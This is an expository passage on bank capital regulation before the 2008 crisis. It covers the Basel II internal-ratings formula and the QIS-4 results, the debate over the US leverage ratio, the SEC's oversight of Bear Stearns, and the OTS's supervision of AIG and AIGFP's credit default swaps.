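The capital required for a loan depended only on that loan, not on what else the bank held. The Basel Committee wanted this property because basing the requirement on each bank's mix of loans would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Essentially the only models with this property assume a very large number of small loans, so that losses specific to individual borrowers average out, and a single risk factor common to all the loans, the economy. The formula therefore assumed that every bank was well diversified. A bank whose mortgages were all in one city needed no more capital than a bank with similar mortgages spread across a continent, unless its supervisor required more under Pillar 2.

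Because Basel II's formula uses one factor for the whole economy, a once-in-a-thousand-years recession would hit every bank at once. Banks that each met the standard of one failure in a thousand years could therefore still fail together.

The Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. If the bank that reports a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 20% has a true PD of 1%, and the rest of the formula is right, its losses exceed its capital and reserves about once in 140 years instead of once in 1,000. If its true LGD is also 40%, they do so about once in 20 years. The two errors are likely to occur together, because falling house prices increase defaults and reduce what the bank recovers from each sale.

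The formula automatically raised the PD to a crisis level but did not adjust the LGD. The Committee considered a similar conversion for the LGD but decided against it because banks' methods were still developing. Instead, it asked banks to supply an LGD that already reflected a downturn.

Supervisors set the correlation partly from banks' own figures. The Committee took the capital that large international banks thought their household loans needed and calculated the correlation that would produce it. It also derived correlations from supervisors' records of past losses, and settled on 0.15 for mortgages. At a correlation of 0.30, the risk weight of the 1% mortgage would have been 54%, slightly above the Basel I figure.

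### How a bank won approval

A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use the IRB approach, and the Basel Committee required the bank to prove that it qualified. The bank first had to build a rating system. For company loans, the system needed at least seven grades for borrowers that had not defaulted, and written criteria clear enough for an outsider to reproduce the ratings. Someone who did not stand to gain from the loan had to assign or approve each rating, and a risk unit independent of the lending staff had to run the system.

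The bank then needed at least five years of default and loss data for PDs and for all estimates on household loans, and at least seven years for the LGD on company loans. During a three-year transition, national supervisors could accept as little as two years of data for household loans and for the PDs of foundation banks, with the minimum rising by one year annually. In Britain and the United States, even five years of data ending in 2006 would have covered a long rise in house prices. The Committee warned that short histories might miss very long cycles in house prices, so it barred banks from using a mortgage LGD below 10% during the transition.

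Under the formula's assumptions, most years have slightly fewer defaults than average and a few have far more, so a bank that relies on data from calm years will underestimate PD. With a true PD of 1% and a correlation of 0.15, the default rate is below 1% in about two years out of three, and the median is 0.58%. A bank that used 0.58% as its PD in good faith would get a risk weight of 17% instead of 25%. The Committee required banks to use long-run averages and to add a margin for error, larger where data were poor, but it left the size of the margin to the bank and its supervisor.

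The bank then had to validate its model by showing that it predicted well, had no known material bias and worked on data not used to build it. After approval, the bank had to keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Validating a credit model was much harder than backtesting a trading model, because a trading model yields about 250 results a year and a loan portfolio yields only one default rate. Having thousands of borrowers does not make up for the shortage of years, because the same economy affects them all.

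The bank also had to run stress tests, but these could be mild. The Committee said it did not intend to require banks to consider worst cases, and gave two consecutive quarters of zero growth as an example of a scenario they could use.

Another safeguard was the use test. A bank's estimates had to play an essential role in its own business, including approving loans, managing risk and dividing capital between departments, and the bank had to have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years. Supervisors would not accept a system built only to obtain lower capital requirements. A bank that reported default probabilities it knew to be too low would therefore also underprice its loans and lose money.

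The test had two gaps. A bank could use different figures for pricing if it documented the difference and convinced the supervisor that it was reasonable. The test also could not detect optimistic estimates that a bank itself believed, because the bank would use them in its own lending.

Finally, the new requirement took over gradually. A bank first calculated its capital under both accords for a year or more. After that, temporary floors limited how far its requirement could fall below the Basel I level:

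| Year beginning | Foundation banks | Advanced banks |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | 95% of Basel I | Calculation under both accords |
| End of 2007 | 90% | 90% |
| End of 2008 | 80% | 80% |

A bank that needed $80 million under Basel I and $50 million under the advanced formula would have had to hold $72 million in 2008 and $64 million in 2009. The Committee was prepared to keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged, but expected floors based on the 1988 weights to become impractical. It adopted a permanent output floor only after the crisis.

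The process gave supervisors more data, because banks had to collect records that many had never kept. It also depended heavily on the skill of agency staff, who had to judge whether five years of defaults were representative and whether a margin for error was large enough.

### The fourth impact study

American regulators tested the rules before adopting them. In October 2004 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to calculate how much capital they would need under the advanced option. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), usually known as QIS-4, reports the results from 26 institutions.

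| Type of lending | Change in required capital, all banks together | Change at the median bank |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit lines | −74.3% | −78.6% |
| Other home mortgages | −61.4% | −72.7% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −21.9% | −29.7% |
| Credit cards | +66.0% | +62.8% |
| Total, allowing for loan-loss reserves | −15.5% | −26.3% |

The total fell this much even though it included a new charge for operational risk. Core capital requirements fell by 22% overall and by more than 31% at half the banks.

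The four agencies could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that banks would eventually need. Some banks lacked the systems to account for collateral and guarantees, and a few had used cautious guesses where they had no data. Both would have made the figures too high. But only a handful had adjusted any LGDs for a downturn, and many had too few years of data or none from a recession, which could have made the figures too low. The results also depended on the state of the economy. A similar exercise during the weaker economy of 2002 had shown a fall of only 6% for American banks, although its rules and participants were somewhat different. The agencies estimated that requirements for some types of loan could swing by 20% or more between a boom and a recession, so banks would need the least capital just before losses arrived.

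The banks' results also differed greatly. For ordinary mortgages, a quarter of the banks had average risk weights of 8.4% or less and another quarter had 24.0% or more. For home-equity lines, the same quartile cutoffs for LGD were 17% and 51%. The gaps could have been legitimate if some banks had safer customers, so the agencies checked whether they did.

The agencies asked a subset of the banks about large corporate loans that several lenders share. The capital that banks assigned to the same loans varied significantly, and some banks consistently assigned less than others. The agencies then asked several banks about mortgages with the same specified features, such as a given credit score, a loan of 80% of the house's value and at least three years of payments. The banks' results still differed materially. The agencies concluded that differences in data and methods mattered more than differences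 in customers.

This trial run produced the most useful evidence about Basel II before it took effect. The agencies noted that the rules were not yet final and that supervisors had not checked the banks' systems, and they expected many of the shortcomings to disappear. But they also found that some of the variation came from choices the rules allowed, such as which years of data to use, and they could not say how much. Better preparation would not have removed that variation. Researchers who studied banks' estimates after 2007 also compared similar loans.

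### The leverage ratio

QIS-4 intensified a dispute about whether American banks should still have to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which the Basel Accords did not require. The ratio counted only core capital, and the minimum was generally 4%, or 5% for a bank that wanted the top regulatory category.

Under Basel II, a bank that held only mortgages with a 25% risk weight would need $1 of core capital per $100 of mortgages. A 4% leverage ratio would require $4, so the bank would gain almost nothing from Basel II as long as the leverage ratio remained.

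Senior figures at the Federal Reserve expected regulators to drop the leverage ratio. Herring (2007), in slides for a talk, quotes Susan Bies, a Federal Reserve governor, as saying in March 2005 that "the leverage ratio down the road has got to disappear". He also reports Greenspan's view that regulators could phase it out, and suggests that this prospect helped persuade the largest banks to support the accord.

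The next month, the four agencies said they were concerned by the size of the fall in QIS-4 and the spread between banks. In September 2005 they published a slower timetable and said that the leverage ratio would stay. In November the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told the Senate Banking Committee that the QIS-4 results were "unacceptable" and recommended keeping the ratio, according to an FDIC press release (2005). The FDIC had an interest in the matter because it would have to repay depositors if a bank's capital ran out.

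On the evidence available in 2005, the FDIC had the better argument for keeping the leverage ratio. Critics objected that a leverage ratio gives banks a reason to prefer risky assets, the same concern that had led to risk weights in 1988. But that objection assumes that the risk weights are roughly right. QIS-4 had just shown banks assigning quite different amounts of capital to the same loans, and they could not all have been correct. A leverage ratio measures risk poorly, but a bank cannot reduce the capital it requires by changing an estimate.

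The agencies' formal proposal, published in September 2006, kept the ratio and added temporary floors. Investment Executive reported that a bank would need its main federal supervisor's approval to move to each lower floor. By then Bies was defending the proposal, arguing that its safeguards would keep capital strong.

### Did the large banks write the rules?

Ranjit Lall, a researcher in international relations at Oxford, thinks the trouble began much earlier. In *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009), he argues that large international banks captured the Committee, meaning they steered it to serve their interests at the public's expense. His main evidence is the order of events.

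The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for big American and European banks, began pressing for the use of banks' own credit measures in November 1997. Supervisors were sceptical, and in September 1998 Bank of England staff spoke of "significant hurdles". The Committee's first proposals, in June 1999, concentrated on rating agencies' grades and gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs. The IIF set up a group on capital rules that month, and in 2000 it published a report urging the Committee to accept banks' ratings. The Committee's second proposals, in January 2001, contained a full internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

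Lall attributes this access to personal ties. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Committee, had helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during most of the work, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was close to the IIF's managing director. The Committee met in private and published no minutes. Small American banks and regulators in developing countries mostly joined the debate after the second proposals, when the structure was already set. A vice president of an American association of small banks told Lall that by then the large banks had convinced the Committee.

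In 1999 the Committee proposed a 20% risk weight for the safest slices of securitised loans. After lobbying by the securitisation industry, the final risk weight for IRB banks was as low as 7%, or 56 cents of capital per $100 of exposure.

The counterargument is that the Committee was moving capital from safe assets to risky ones while keeping the total the same. Cornford describes this as the Committee's intention, and says that it would apply a scaling factor to IRB requirements if an impact study showed the total changing. The 1.06 multiplier was the Committee's best estimate of that factor. Lall is wrong to claim that the aims of 1999, including maintaining overall capital, had vanished from the final accord. The Committee said in the 2004 text that it might apply the factor "to broadly maintain the aggregate level of minimum capital requirements". A fall in mortgage capital alone does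 not contradict that aim, since mortgages had been much safer than company loans for decades, and credit card requirements rose.

The impact studies are less favourable to the Committee. QIS-4 left out the 1.06 multiplier, but capital requirements would still have fallen by about 10% if the multiplier had applied to the whole requirement. A fifth study in 2006 found, according to Lall, that advanced banks' requirements would fall by between 7.1% and 26.7%, while those of banks using the standardised option would rise by 1.7%. The Committee nevertheless kept the multiplier at 1.06. Large banks were also the most likely to qualify for the advanced option because of the cost of compliance, which a survey cited by Cornford put at between £6 million and £90 million for each institution.

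Lall shows convincingly that large banks had earlier and better access than anyone else and got much of what they asked for. He does less to show that the Committee would have chosen differently without them. Arbitrage was eroding the old risk weights, which gave the Committee its own reason to want finer ones, and only the banks had the data to produce those. A supervisor in that position can adopt an industry's proposal without being corrupted or deceived. The Committee's more avoidable failure was that it did not raise the multiplier when the studies showed that advanced banks' requirements would fall, although it had promised to hold total capital steady.

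### When Basel II took effect

The Committee scheduled the simpler options for the end of 2006 and the most advanced for a year later, but each country had to write the accord into its own law.

| Place | When the rules took effect | What applied |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 January 2007 | Standardised and foundation options, including banks' own PDs and LGDs for household loans. Banks could stay on the old rules until the end of 2007. The advanced option for company loans began on 1 January 2008 |
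| Britain | 1 January 2007 | The same, through FSA rules that applied the EU directive |
| United States | 1 April 2008 | The advanced option only, compulsory for the largest banks. They had to run it alongside the old rules first |

In the United States, the FDIC's *Proposed Supervisory Guidance for Internal Ratings-Based Systems for Credit Risk* (2007) was still a draft for public comment a few months before the crisis. The agencies published the final rule in December 2007, but no bank could use it to set its official capital requirement before 2009, and none did until 2014. Regulators expected only about 20 American banks to adopt it.

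When the mortgage crisis broke in the summer of 2007, American commercial banks such as Citigroup and Washington Mutual were still under Basel I, which gave mortgages a 50% risk weight and let the largest banks use value-at-risk models for trading. The main American exception was five investment banks, which the SEC had allowed since 2004 to calculate capital by methods based on the Basel standards. In Europe, some banks had only just switched to Basel II. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, adopted the IRB approach in June 2007, three months before it needed emergency support.

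These dates rule out the simplest claim that Basel II caused the crisis, but Lall argues that banks changed their behaviour in anticipation of the new rules. Several banks ran the new calculations from 2005, and a senior investment banker told Lall that his firm had studied the implications from the day the accord came out. Mortgages on American banks' balance sheets rose from 20% of GDP in 2004 to 26% in March 2008.

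Banks plausibly anticipated the new rules to some extent, since a 25-year mortgage made in 2005 would be under them for most of its term. But an American bank that made one still had to hold $4 of capital per $100 lent, and low interest rates and rising house prices were reason enough to lend. The argument is stronger for Europe, where lower requirements were certain and would take effect soon. For the large American commercial banks, the rules that failed in 2007 were mostly those of 1988 and 1996.

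## 2004 to 2008: the SEC, Bear Stearns and a voluntary regime built on models

Until 2004 no agency supervised the five largest American investment banks as whole groups. Each had a holding company that owned a broker-dealer, which trades securities for itself and its customers, and other businesses that often had no regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated only the broker-dealers. After one of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008, a senator asked the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to examine how the agency had supervised the bank. The office published its findings in *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), also known as Report 446-A.

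The SEC had long known that a parent company could bring down its broker-dealer. According to a companion audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, in 1990 the securities group Drexel Burnham Lambert moved about $220 million from its broker-dealer to its holding company in three weeks without the SEC's knowledge. The group could not repay its short-term debts, and the broker-dealer went bankrupt. Congress then required larger broker-dealers to report on their parents. But by 2008 SEC staff were studying the reports of only six of the 146 firms that filed, and nearly a third of the firms had not filed as required.

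### Why the firms volunteered

In June 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, under which it would supervise a whole investment banking group if the group agreed. Congress had given no agency the power to do this without the group's consent.

The pressure to agree came from a 2002 EU directive, which required foreign financial groups operating in the EU to show that a regulator at home supervised the entire group. American firms without such a regulator faced extra capital charges or the cost of setting up a separate European holding company. The Office of Thrift Supervision sought European recognition too.

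Under the SEC's standard rule, a broker-dealer deducted a fixed percentage from the value of each holding when calculating its capital. The programme attracted firms because it let them base the deduction on their own models instead. For example, a fixed deduction of 15% on a $1 billion portfolio would be $150 million. If the firm's model gave the portfolio a one-day VaR of $10 million, converting that to a ten-day figure and multiplying by three, as in the 1996 Basel rules, would give a deduction of about $95 million.

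In return, each firm agreed to several conditions:

- It calculated capital for the whole group by the Basel method and warned the SEC if the capital ratio was likely to fall below 10%, the Federal Reserve's mark for a "well-capitalized" bank group.
- It held enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured borrowing, meaning loans with no collateral behind them. From April 2006 this meant a pool of at least $10 billion, or $5 billion for Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five.
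- It documented its risk controls, reported regularly and opened the holding company's books to SEC inspectors.

About 13 people in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets monitored the firms, with a team of three for each firm. They relied mainly on meetings with the firms' staff and on monthly and quarterly filings. Another seven people were responsible for inspections. They completed none in the 18 months after the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved that job to the division in March 2007, although three were under way. According to the companion audit, the SEC's consolidated programmes covered seven groups, including two that the Federal Reserve also supervised, and these seven held about 70% of the spare cash in American brokerage customers' accounts.

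### Bear Stearns met the requirements

Bear Stearns had less capital than several of its rivals and depended heavily on mortgage securities. Two hedge funds it managed collapsed in June 2007 after losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that the firm was short of cash, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The Federal Reserve provided emergency funding that Friday, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm that Sunday. Shareholders eventually received $10 a share, compared with a price of $158 the previous April.

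| Measure | Requirement | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Group capital ratio | 10% | Above 10% throughout, including the final week |
| Pool of liquid assets | $5 billion | $21 billion in early March 2008, up from $7.6 billion in May 2007 |
| Leverage | No limit | About 33 to 1 |

The capital and liquidity figures came from Bear Stearns, and the auditors did not recalculate them, so even the official finding that the firm had complied depended on its own data.

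At leverage of 33 to 1, a 3% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' stake. A group with that leverage can still report a 10% capital ratio if its models and risk weights put its risk-weighted assets at $30 for every $100 it owns.

The SEC's liquidity rule, which tested whether a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans, failed because it assumed that lenders would always accept good collateral. Bear had been replacing unsecured borrowing with secured borrowing since late 2006, which made it more dependent on that assumption. In March 2008 lenders refused to lend even against high-quality mortgage securities worth more than the loan.

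Bear's planners had been more realistic. From November 2006 they used a 60-day test that counted existing credit lines but did not assume that secured funding would always be available. The SEC's staff replied that neither they nor other regulators had expected lenders to refuse collateral as good as US Treasury bonds. That was probably true, but a firm they supervised was already planning for something close to it.

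Cox blamed a loss of confidence and insisted that the firm had been well capitalised. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, disagreed. By March 2008, investors were demanding 4.6 percentage points more interest on Bear's ten-year bonds than on Treasuries, which suggested that they thought the firm had too little capital. Bear raised no new capital in 2007 or 2008, and Kyle found no sign that SEC staff had pressed it to do so before March.

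The staff's account partly supports Kyle. The staff wrote that secured lenders withdrew because they feared Bear would suffer larger losses. More capital should have reduced that fear, although nobody can say how much would have been enough.

### What the models left out

According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, Bear's VaR did not capture rising credit spreads on prime and near-prime mortgage securities that were not backed by a government-sponsored agency. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand over a government bond. A security's price falls when its spread rises, so the VaR omitted one of the main ways Bear's mortgage securities could lose value.

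Suppose a trading desk holds $1 billion of these securities and bets against government bonds to cancel out the effect of interest rates. A VaR that covers interest rates but not spreads will show almost no risk. If spreads rise by two percentage points and each point cuts the price by 4%, the desk loses $80 million.

Stress tests could have covered the gap. When Bear applied to join the programme in 2005, it showed the SEC's staff its proposals for scenarios in which mortgage spreads rose sharply. Kyle found no evidence that the firm ran these scenarios or discussed them with the staff before 2007.

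When Bear joined the programme, its models for pricing mortgages also appeared to omit house prices, borrowers' credit scores and rates of late payment. The firm added house prices and a scenario for a housing-led recession only towards the end of 2007. By then its mortgage holdings had lost much of their value and were hard to sell.

Traders had mostly relied on market prices instead of these models. The SEC's staff defended this, pointing out that accounting standards rank recent trades above model estimates. They were right about normal markets, but when trading dries up there are no recent prices, and a firm must rely on its models just when errors in them cost the most.

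Kyle also concluded that Bear used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. The risk managers calculated the reported figure with one set of models while traders hedged with others, so the SEC saw a different level of risk than the traders thought they were taking. Different desks sometimes held opposite positions in subprime mortgages, and the risk managers had trouble explaining how the desks' figures related to the total. Basel II's use test was meant to prevent this kind of split between reporting and risk management. The SEC staff replied that the firm did apply VaR across all its desks. That does not answer Kyle's objection, because a firm can calculate VaR for every desk and still base its decisions on something else.

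Even a basic input such as the price of a contract could be unreliable. As the market worsened, Bear and its trading partners increasingly disagreed about what their contracts were worth. If Bear records a $10 million gain on a contract and the other firm records a $5 million gain on the same contract, together they have counted $15 million that does not exist. The auditors wanted the SEC to make sure firms could not inflate their capital in this way. The staff said that such disputes were unavoidable and that Bear's were much smaller than other firms'.

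### What the SEC's staff knew

The staff had noticed most of these problems. The auditors and the staff disagreed about whether the response was adequate:

| What the staff knew | What the auditors found | The staff's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bear's mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits | Staff made no effort to limit them | The SEC's job was to check that Bear controlled its risks, not to choose its business strategy |
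| Leverage was high | Staff made no effort to reduce it | Leverage is a crude measure that treats a Treasury bond like an emerging-market share |
| Bear had too few mortgage experts and was slow to review its mortgage models | Staff missed a chance in 2006 to press the firm hard | Bear responded to their concerns and reviewed the models between September 2006 and December 2007 |
| Bear had lent heavily to one of its failing hedge funds | Staff did not press for a much larger capital charge | The collateral was worth more than the loan, and Basel II did not require a larger charge |

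The hedge fund loan shows how a rule could understate risk without anyone breaking it outright. The fund had few assets besides the collateral it had pledged. Its investors would gain if the collateral rose in value, but Bear would lose if it fell far enough. Kyle argued that Bear should therefore have held at least as much capital as if it had owned the collateral itself. Bear later took over much of what was left of the portfolio and wrote down its value.

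In the spring of 2006 SEC staff examined trouble at a Bear subsidiary and, in Kyle's view, identified exactly the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis within a year. They did not get Bear to add a collapse of the subprime market to its scenarios. In early 2007 Bear wrote down the riskiest slices of its mortgage deals, and the staff described the losses as worse than the firm could have predicted a year before. Senator Grassley's request for the audit (Grassley, 2008) came with a *Wall Street Journal* article about a separate SEC investigation in 2005. A branch office had planned to recommend charges against Bear for mispricing about $63 million of mortgage securities, but the SEC later dropped the matter.

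Some of the checks on the firms' controls were weak from the start. The SEC approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished examining them. It approved Bear in November 2005, before the inspectors had sent the firm their letter of deficiencies. The staff said the commissioners knew the inspectors' findings and that they had discussed the problems with the firms. But the SEC never inspected the whole Bear group again.

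When Cox transferred inspections in 2007, unresolved findings were not followed up because the Division of Trading and Markets thought this was the old inspection office's job, and that office thought it no longer was. The division said it had made sure the important findings were resolved.

The 2004 rule also required each firm's outside auditors to report on its risk controls. The division let the firms' internal auditors do this instead, apparently without the authority to change the rule. It explained that outside auditors, afraid of being sued, would only tick boxes, while internal auditors would check whether the controls worked. Both points are plausible, but the change removed one of the few checks by people who did not work for the firm.

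### Lack of power or lack of will?

Cox blamed the programme's design. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the SEC's mandate looked weaker than intended because firms could leave whenever they liked.

His own staff undermined that defence. In their reply to the audit, they said they had always believed they could make a firm raise capital or shrink its balance sheet, because the rule let the SEC impose extra conditions in the public interest. They also said they had told firms to reduce large exposures to particular countries or instruments. After Bear collapsed, they required the remaining four firms to enlarge their pools of liquid assets, although the programme's legal basis had not changed.

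That last example is weaker than it looks, because firms that had just watched a rival fail had their own reasons to comply. The division also told the auditors that a firm's freedom to leave made it harder to impose stricter rules. But a firm that left would have lost the right to use its models for capital and could have faced restrictions in Europe, so the SEC had some bargaining power. The SEC does not seem to have used much of that power on Bear's mortgages.

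The best explanation is probably that the staff did not think the evidence was alarming enough to justify a fight. Kyle thought they behaved as if they could not demand more capital while the ratio stayed above 10%, though the staff denied believing this. Still, a supervisor challenging a profitable firm would have had to explain why its official ratio was wrong, and the staff had no calculation of their own to compare it with.

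The auditors wrote that they had not determined why Bear collapsed and had no specific evidence that any of the failings they found contributed directly. The staff complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with them and had relied on informal notes, while the Inspector General said that Kyle had talked with them in detail. The division nevertheless agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. Naked Capitalism's *SEC's Cox Censors Report on Bear Collapse* (2008) reproduced a Bloomberg story that said the Inspector General had deleted 136 references from the public version. According to the story, Grassley posted an unedited copy, in which the auditors wrote that mortgage modelling by Bear's risk managers "floundered for many months".

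The staff's strongest argument was that firms supervised by other agencies, including IndyMac, Fannie Mae and AIG, also failed or needed rescue in 2008. The staff compared themselves to people who had built a ten-foot levee where the standard called for eight feet, and then faced a fifteen-foot surge. The comparison is a fair defence of the 10% ratio, which was stricter than Basel's 8%, but it does not explain why the staff left Bear's known weaknesses in place. By the time Cox announced the end of the programme on 26 September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale and the other two firms were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

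### Did the 2004 rule remove a leverage cap?

According to a popular account of the crisis, the SEC abolished a limit on investment banks' debt in 2004, after which their leverage soared and they failed. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, gave this account some credibility in August 2008 when he blamed the losses on inadequate capital and a lack of constraints on debt. The auditors also supported it by noting that the old rule limited debt to 15 to 1 and the new programme had no limit.

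However, the old limit applied to the broker-dealer, while Bear's 33 to 1 was a figure for the whole group, which had never had an SEC leverage limit. The old limit also used a different measure, comparing debt with net capital, which is capital after deductions for assets that are risky or hard to sell.

Since 1975, the old rule had let a broker-dealer hold net capital worth 2% of certain sums, mostly money that customers owed it, instead of keeping to the debt limit. A firm whose customers owed it $50 billion needed $1 billion of net capital under this option, however much it had borrowed in total. The SEC's staff said that the five firms' broker-dealers, like most large ones, had used this option before 2004. If so, the 2004 rule did not free them from a 15-to-1 cap, because they had not been under one.

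The 2004 rule did weaken a different constraint, the fixed deductions for risky holdings. Under the 2% option, these deductions limited how much a broker-dealer could borrow, and the new rule let firms replace many of them with figures from their own models. Safeguards included a warning to the SEC if a broker-dealer's capital before those deductions fell below $5 billion, and the staff said they also added fixed charges on top of VaR. The change may have let the firms take on more debt, but showing that would require comparing their leverage before and after 2004, and the audit's chart of the five firms' leverage begins in August 2006.

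A fairer criticism of the SEC is that it set no leverage limit when it began supervising whole groups. American bank regulators decided in 2005 to keep their 4% minimum leverage ratio. Bear's leverage of 33 to 1 is equivalent to a ratio of about 3%. The comparison is rough, because investment banks have no insured deposits and count capital differently from commercial banks. But a similar limit would probably have forced Bear to raise capital or sell assets while it could still find willing investors and buyers.

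## 1999 to 2008: the Office of Thrift Supervision and AIG

Like the SEC, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) took on global groups partly to satisfy the EU. The OTS, which mainly supervised savings banks that made home loans, sought European recognition as consolidated supervisor of American International Group (AIG), the world's largest insurer, with more than $1 trillion of assets and 76 million customers in over 130 countries. In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash and the government rescued it, with support that eventually reached $182 billion. Much of the cash drain came from contracts that AIG's own model treated as almost riskless. The OTS had reviewed those contracts fourteen months before the rescue and found no specific concerns.

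### How a small savings bank brought in the OTS

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, also called thrifts, and the American companies that owned them. It granted AIG a savings bank charter in 1999, and the bank opened in 2000. At the end of 2008 the bank held about $1.3 billion, or 0.14% of the group's assets, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts. Because AIG owned this bank, the OTS was the only regulator with explicit authority to look at the whole group.

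Congress designed the law to protect the savings bank, not the group. It passed a first version in 1959 and a fuller one in 1967 to stop parent companies from using insured deposits for their own ends. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), an OTS regional director's testimony to the Panel, traces the same purpose through the later amendments. The 1999 amendment required the OTS to work through a subsidiary's own regulator, such as a state insurance department, if it had one. Companies that other authorities regulated or licensed held about 85% of AIG's capital. AIG Financial Products (AIGFP), the subsidiary that sold the contracts, had no regulator of its own.

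*September 2008*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concludes that AIG chose the OTS because it was a weak supervisor. A former Senate lawyer recalled "a stampede" of firms seeking savings bank charters so that the OTS would supervise them. AIG may well have wanted a light touch in general, but it can hardly have been trying to hide the contracts that did the most damage, because it obtained its charter at least three years before AIGFP began selling them.

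The EU directive of 2002 gave AIG the same reason to want a recognised supervisor at home as it gave the investment banks. C. K. Lee, who ran the OTS unit for global groups, confirmed this in ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*, published two months after the rescue. The OTS also wanted the prestige of recognition abroad. In May 2006 its director, John Reich, told Congress that he was trying to spare American firms extra scrutiny in Europe, including demands to hold more cash and assets against losses.

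In January 2007 the French banking commission, which coordinated AIG's European supervisors, accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor. The decision exempted AIGFP, which did much of its business in London, from British and other European supervision, except for business connected with its French subsidiary, Banque AIG. Britain's Financial Services Authority, unlike the OTS, had been warning publicly about the risks of credit derivatives for several years.

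The OTS had about 1,000 employees and a budget of $250 million. AIG's fees helped fund the agency, and AIG could in principle have left its supervision by giving up its savings bank. In March 2007 GAO found that the agency was small for the range of firms it oversaw. ProPublica reported that the OTS had one insurance specialist for several insurance groups, the largest of which was AIG.

### What AIGFP sold

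AIG set up AIGFP in 1987 and guaranteed all its obligations. Until the spring of 2005 the rating agencies rated AIG AAA, their top grade, so customers treated a promise from AIGFP as one of the safest in the market. In 1998 AIGFP began selling protection against defaults through credit default swaps.

Most of its swaps covered only the safest part of a pool of debts, which the industry called "super senior". Suppose a bank divides the losses on a $1 billion pool of loans into layers:

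| Layer | Size | Loses money when losses on the pool exceed |
|---|---|---|
| First loss | $50 million | 0% |
| Middle | $70 million | 5% |
| AAA | $80 million | 12% |
| Super senior | $800 million | 20% |

If AIGFP covers the super senior layer, it pays nothing until the pool has lost $200 million, or 20%, which is called the attachment point. The rating agencies already gave their top grade to the layer below, so a super senior layer seemed safer than AAA.

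At the end of 2007 AIGFP had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, break down the total:

| Debt that the swaps covered | Amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans, mainly at European banks | $230 billion |
| Prime home mortgages, mainly at European banks | $149 billion |
| Company bonds and pools of company loans | $70 billion |
| Multi-sector pools, which mixed several kinds of debt | $78 billion |

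The protection in the first two rows, $379 billion in total, let banks hold less capital. Under the 1988 Accord, a bank with $1 billion of company loans needed $80 million of capital. If it bought protection on the safest $920 million from Banque AIG, it could treat that part as a claim on a bank, which had a risk weight of 20%. This cut the capital it needed against the $920 million from $73.6 million to $14.7 million. Banque AIG then passed the risk to AIGFP through matching contracts. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called the business "balance sheet rental".

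The buyers paid mainly for the lower risk weight, since losses on such loans would almost never have reached the layer AIGFP covered. AIG expected the banks to cancel the swaps once Basel II let them use their own risk estimates. The swaps lost only $379 million of market value in 2008, about 0.1% of the debt they covered. But the swaps made many European banks' capital ratios depend on AIG's survival. In September 2008 officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worried that an AIG bankruptcy would suddenly raise those banks' capital requirements. McDonald and Paulson doubt that this would have mattered much, because European regulators could have given the banks time to adjust.

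The $78 billion of swaps on multi-sector pools caused most of the trouble. The pools, known as collateralised debt obligations, held bonds backed by home mortgages, commercial property loans, car loans and credit card debt. Many of the mortgages were subprime. In December 2005 AIGFP decided to stop covering pools with subprime loans because it thought lending standards were slipping, but it kept its existing contracts and barely hedged them. In some pools a manager could replace old loans with new ones, so a contract from 2005 could cover mortgages from 2006 and 2007, which defaulted far more often. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, 125 of AIGFP's roughly 44,000 derivative contracts caused its losses.

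AIGFP set aside no capital against the swaps. If the swaps had counted as insurance, state regulators would have required reserves, but federal law barred the states from regulating them. Selling a swap has the same financial result as borrowing money to buy the debt it covers. Counting the swaps as borrowing, McDonald and Paulson put AIG's leverage at the end of 2007 at 16.6 to 1, compared with 11.1 to 1 on its balance sheet.

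### Gary Gorton's model

Gary Gorton, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, built AIGFP's model as a consultant. The model estimated only how much a pool of debts could lose through defaults.

The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Targeted Review* (2007) describes how AIGFP set the attachment point for each deal. AIGFP simulated a long recession, using the worst recorded rates of credit rating downgrades. It then made the assumptions harsher, for example by lowering the debts' ratings or the amount that lenders would recover after a default. It set the attachment point at the loss that the simulation showed, with 99.85% confidence, the pool would not exceed. If that loss was $200 million for a $1 billion pool, AIGFP covered only losses above $200 million. By its own estimate, its chance of ever paying for a default on that deal was then no more than 0.15%.

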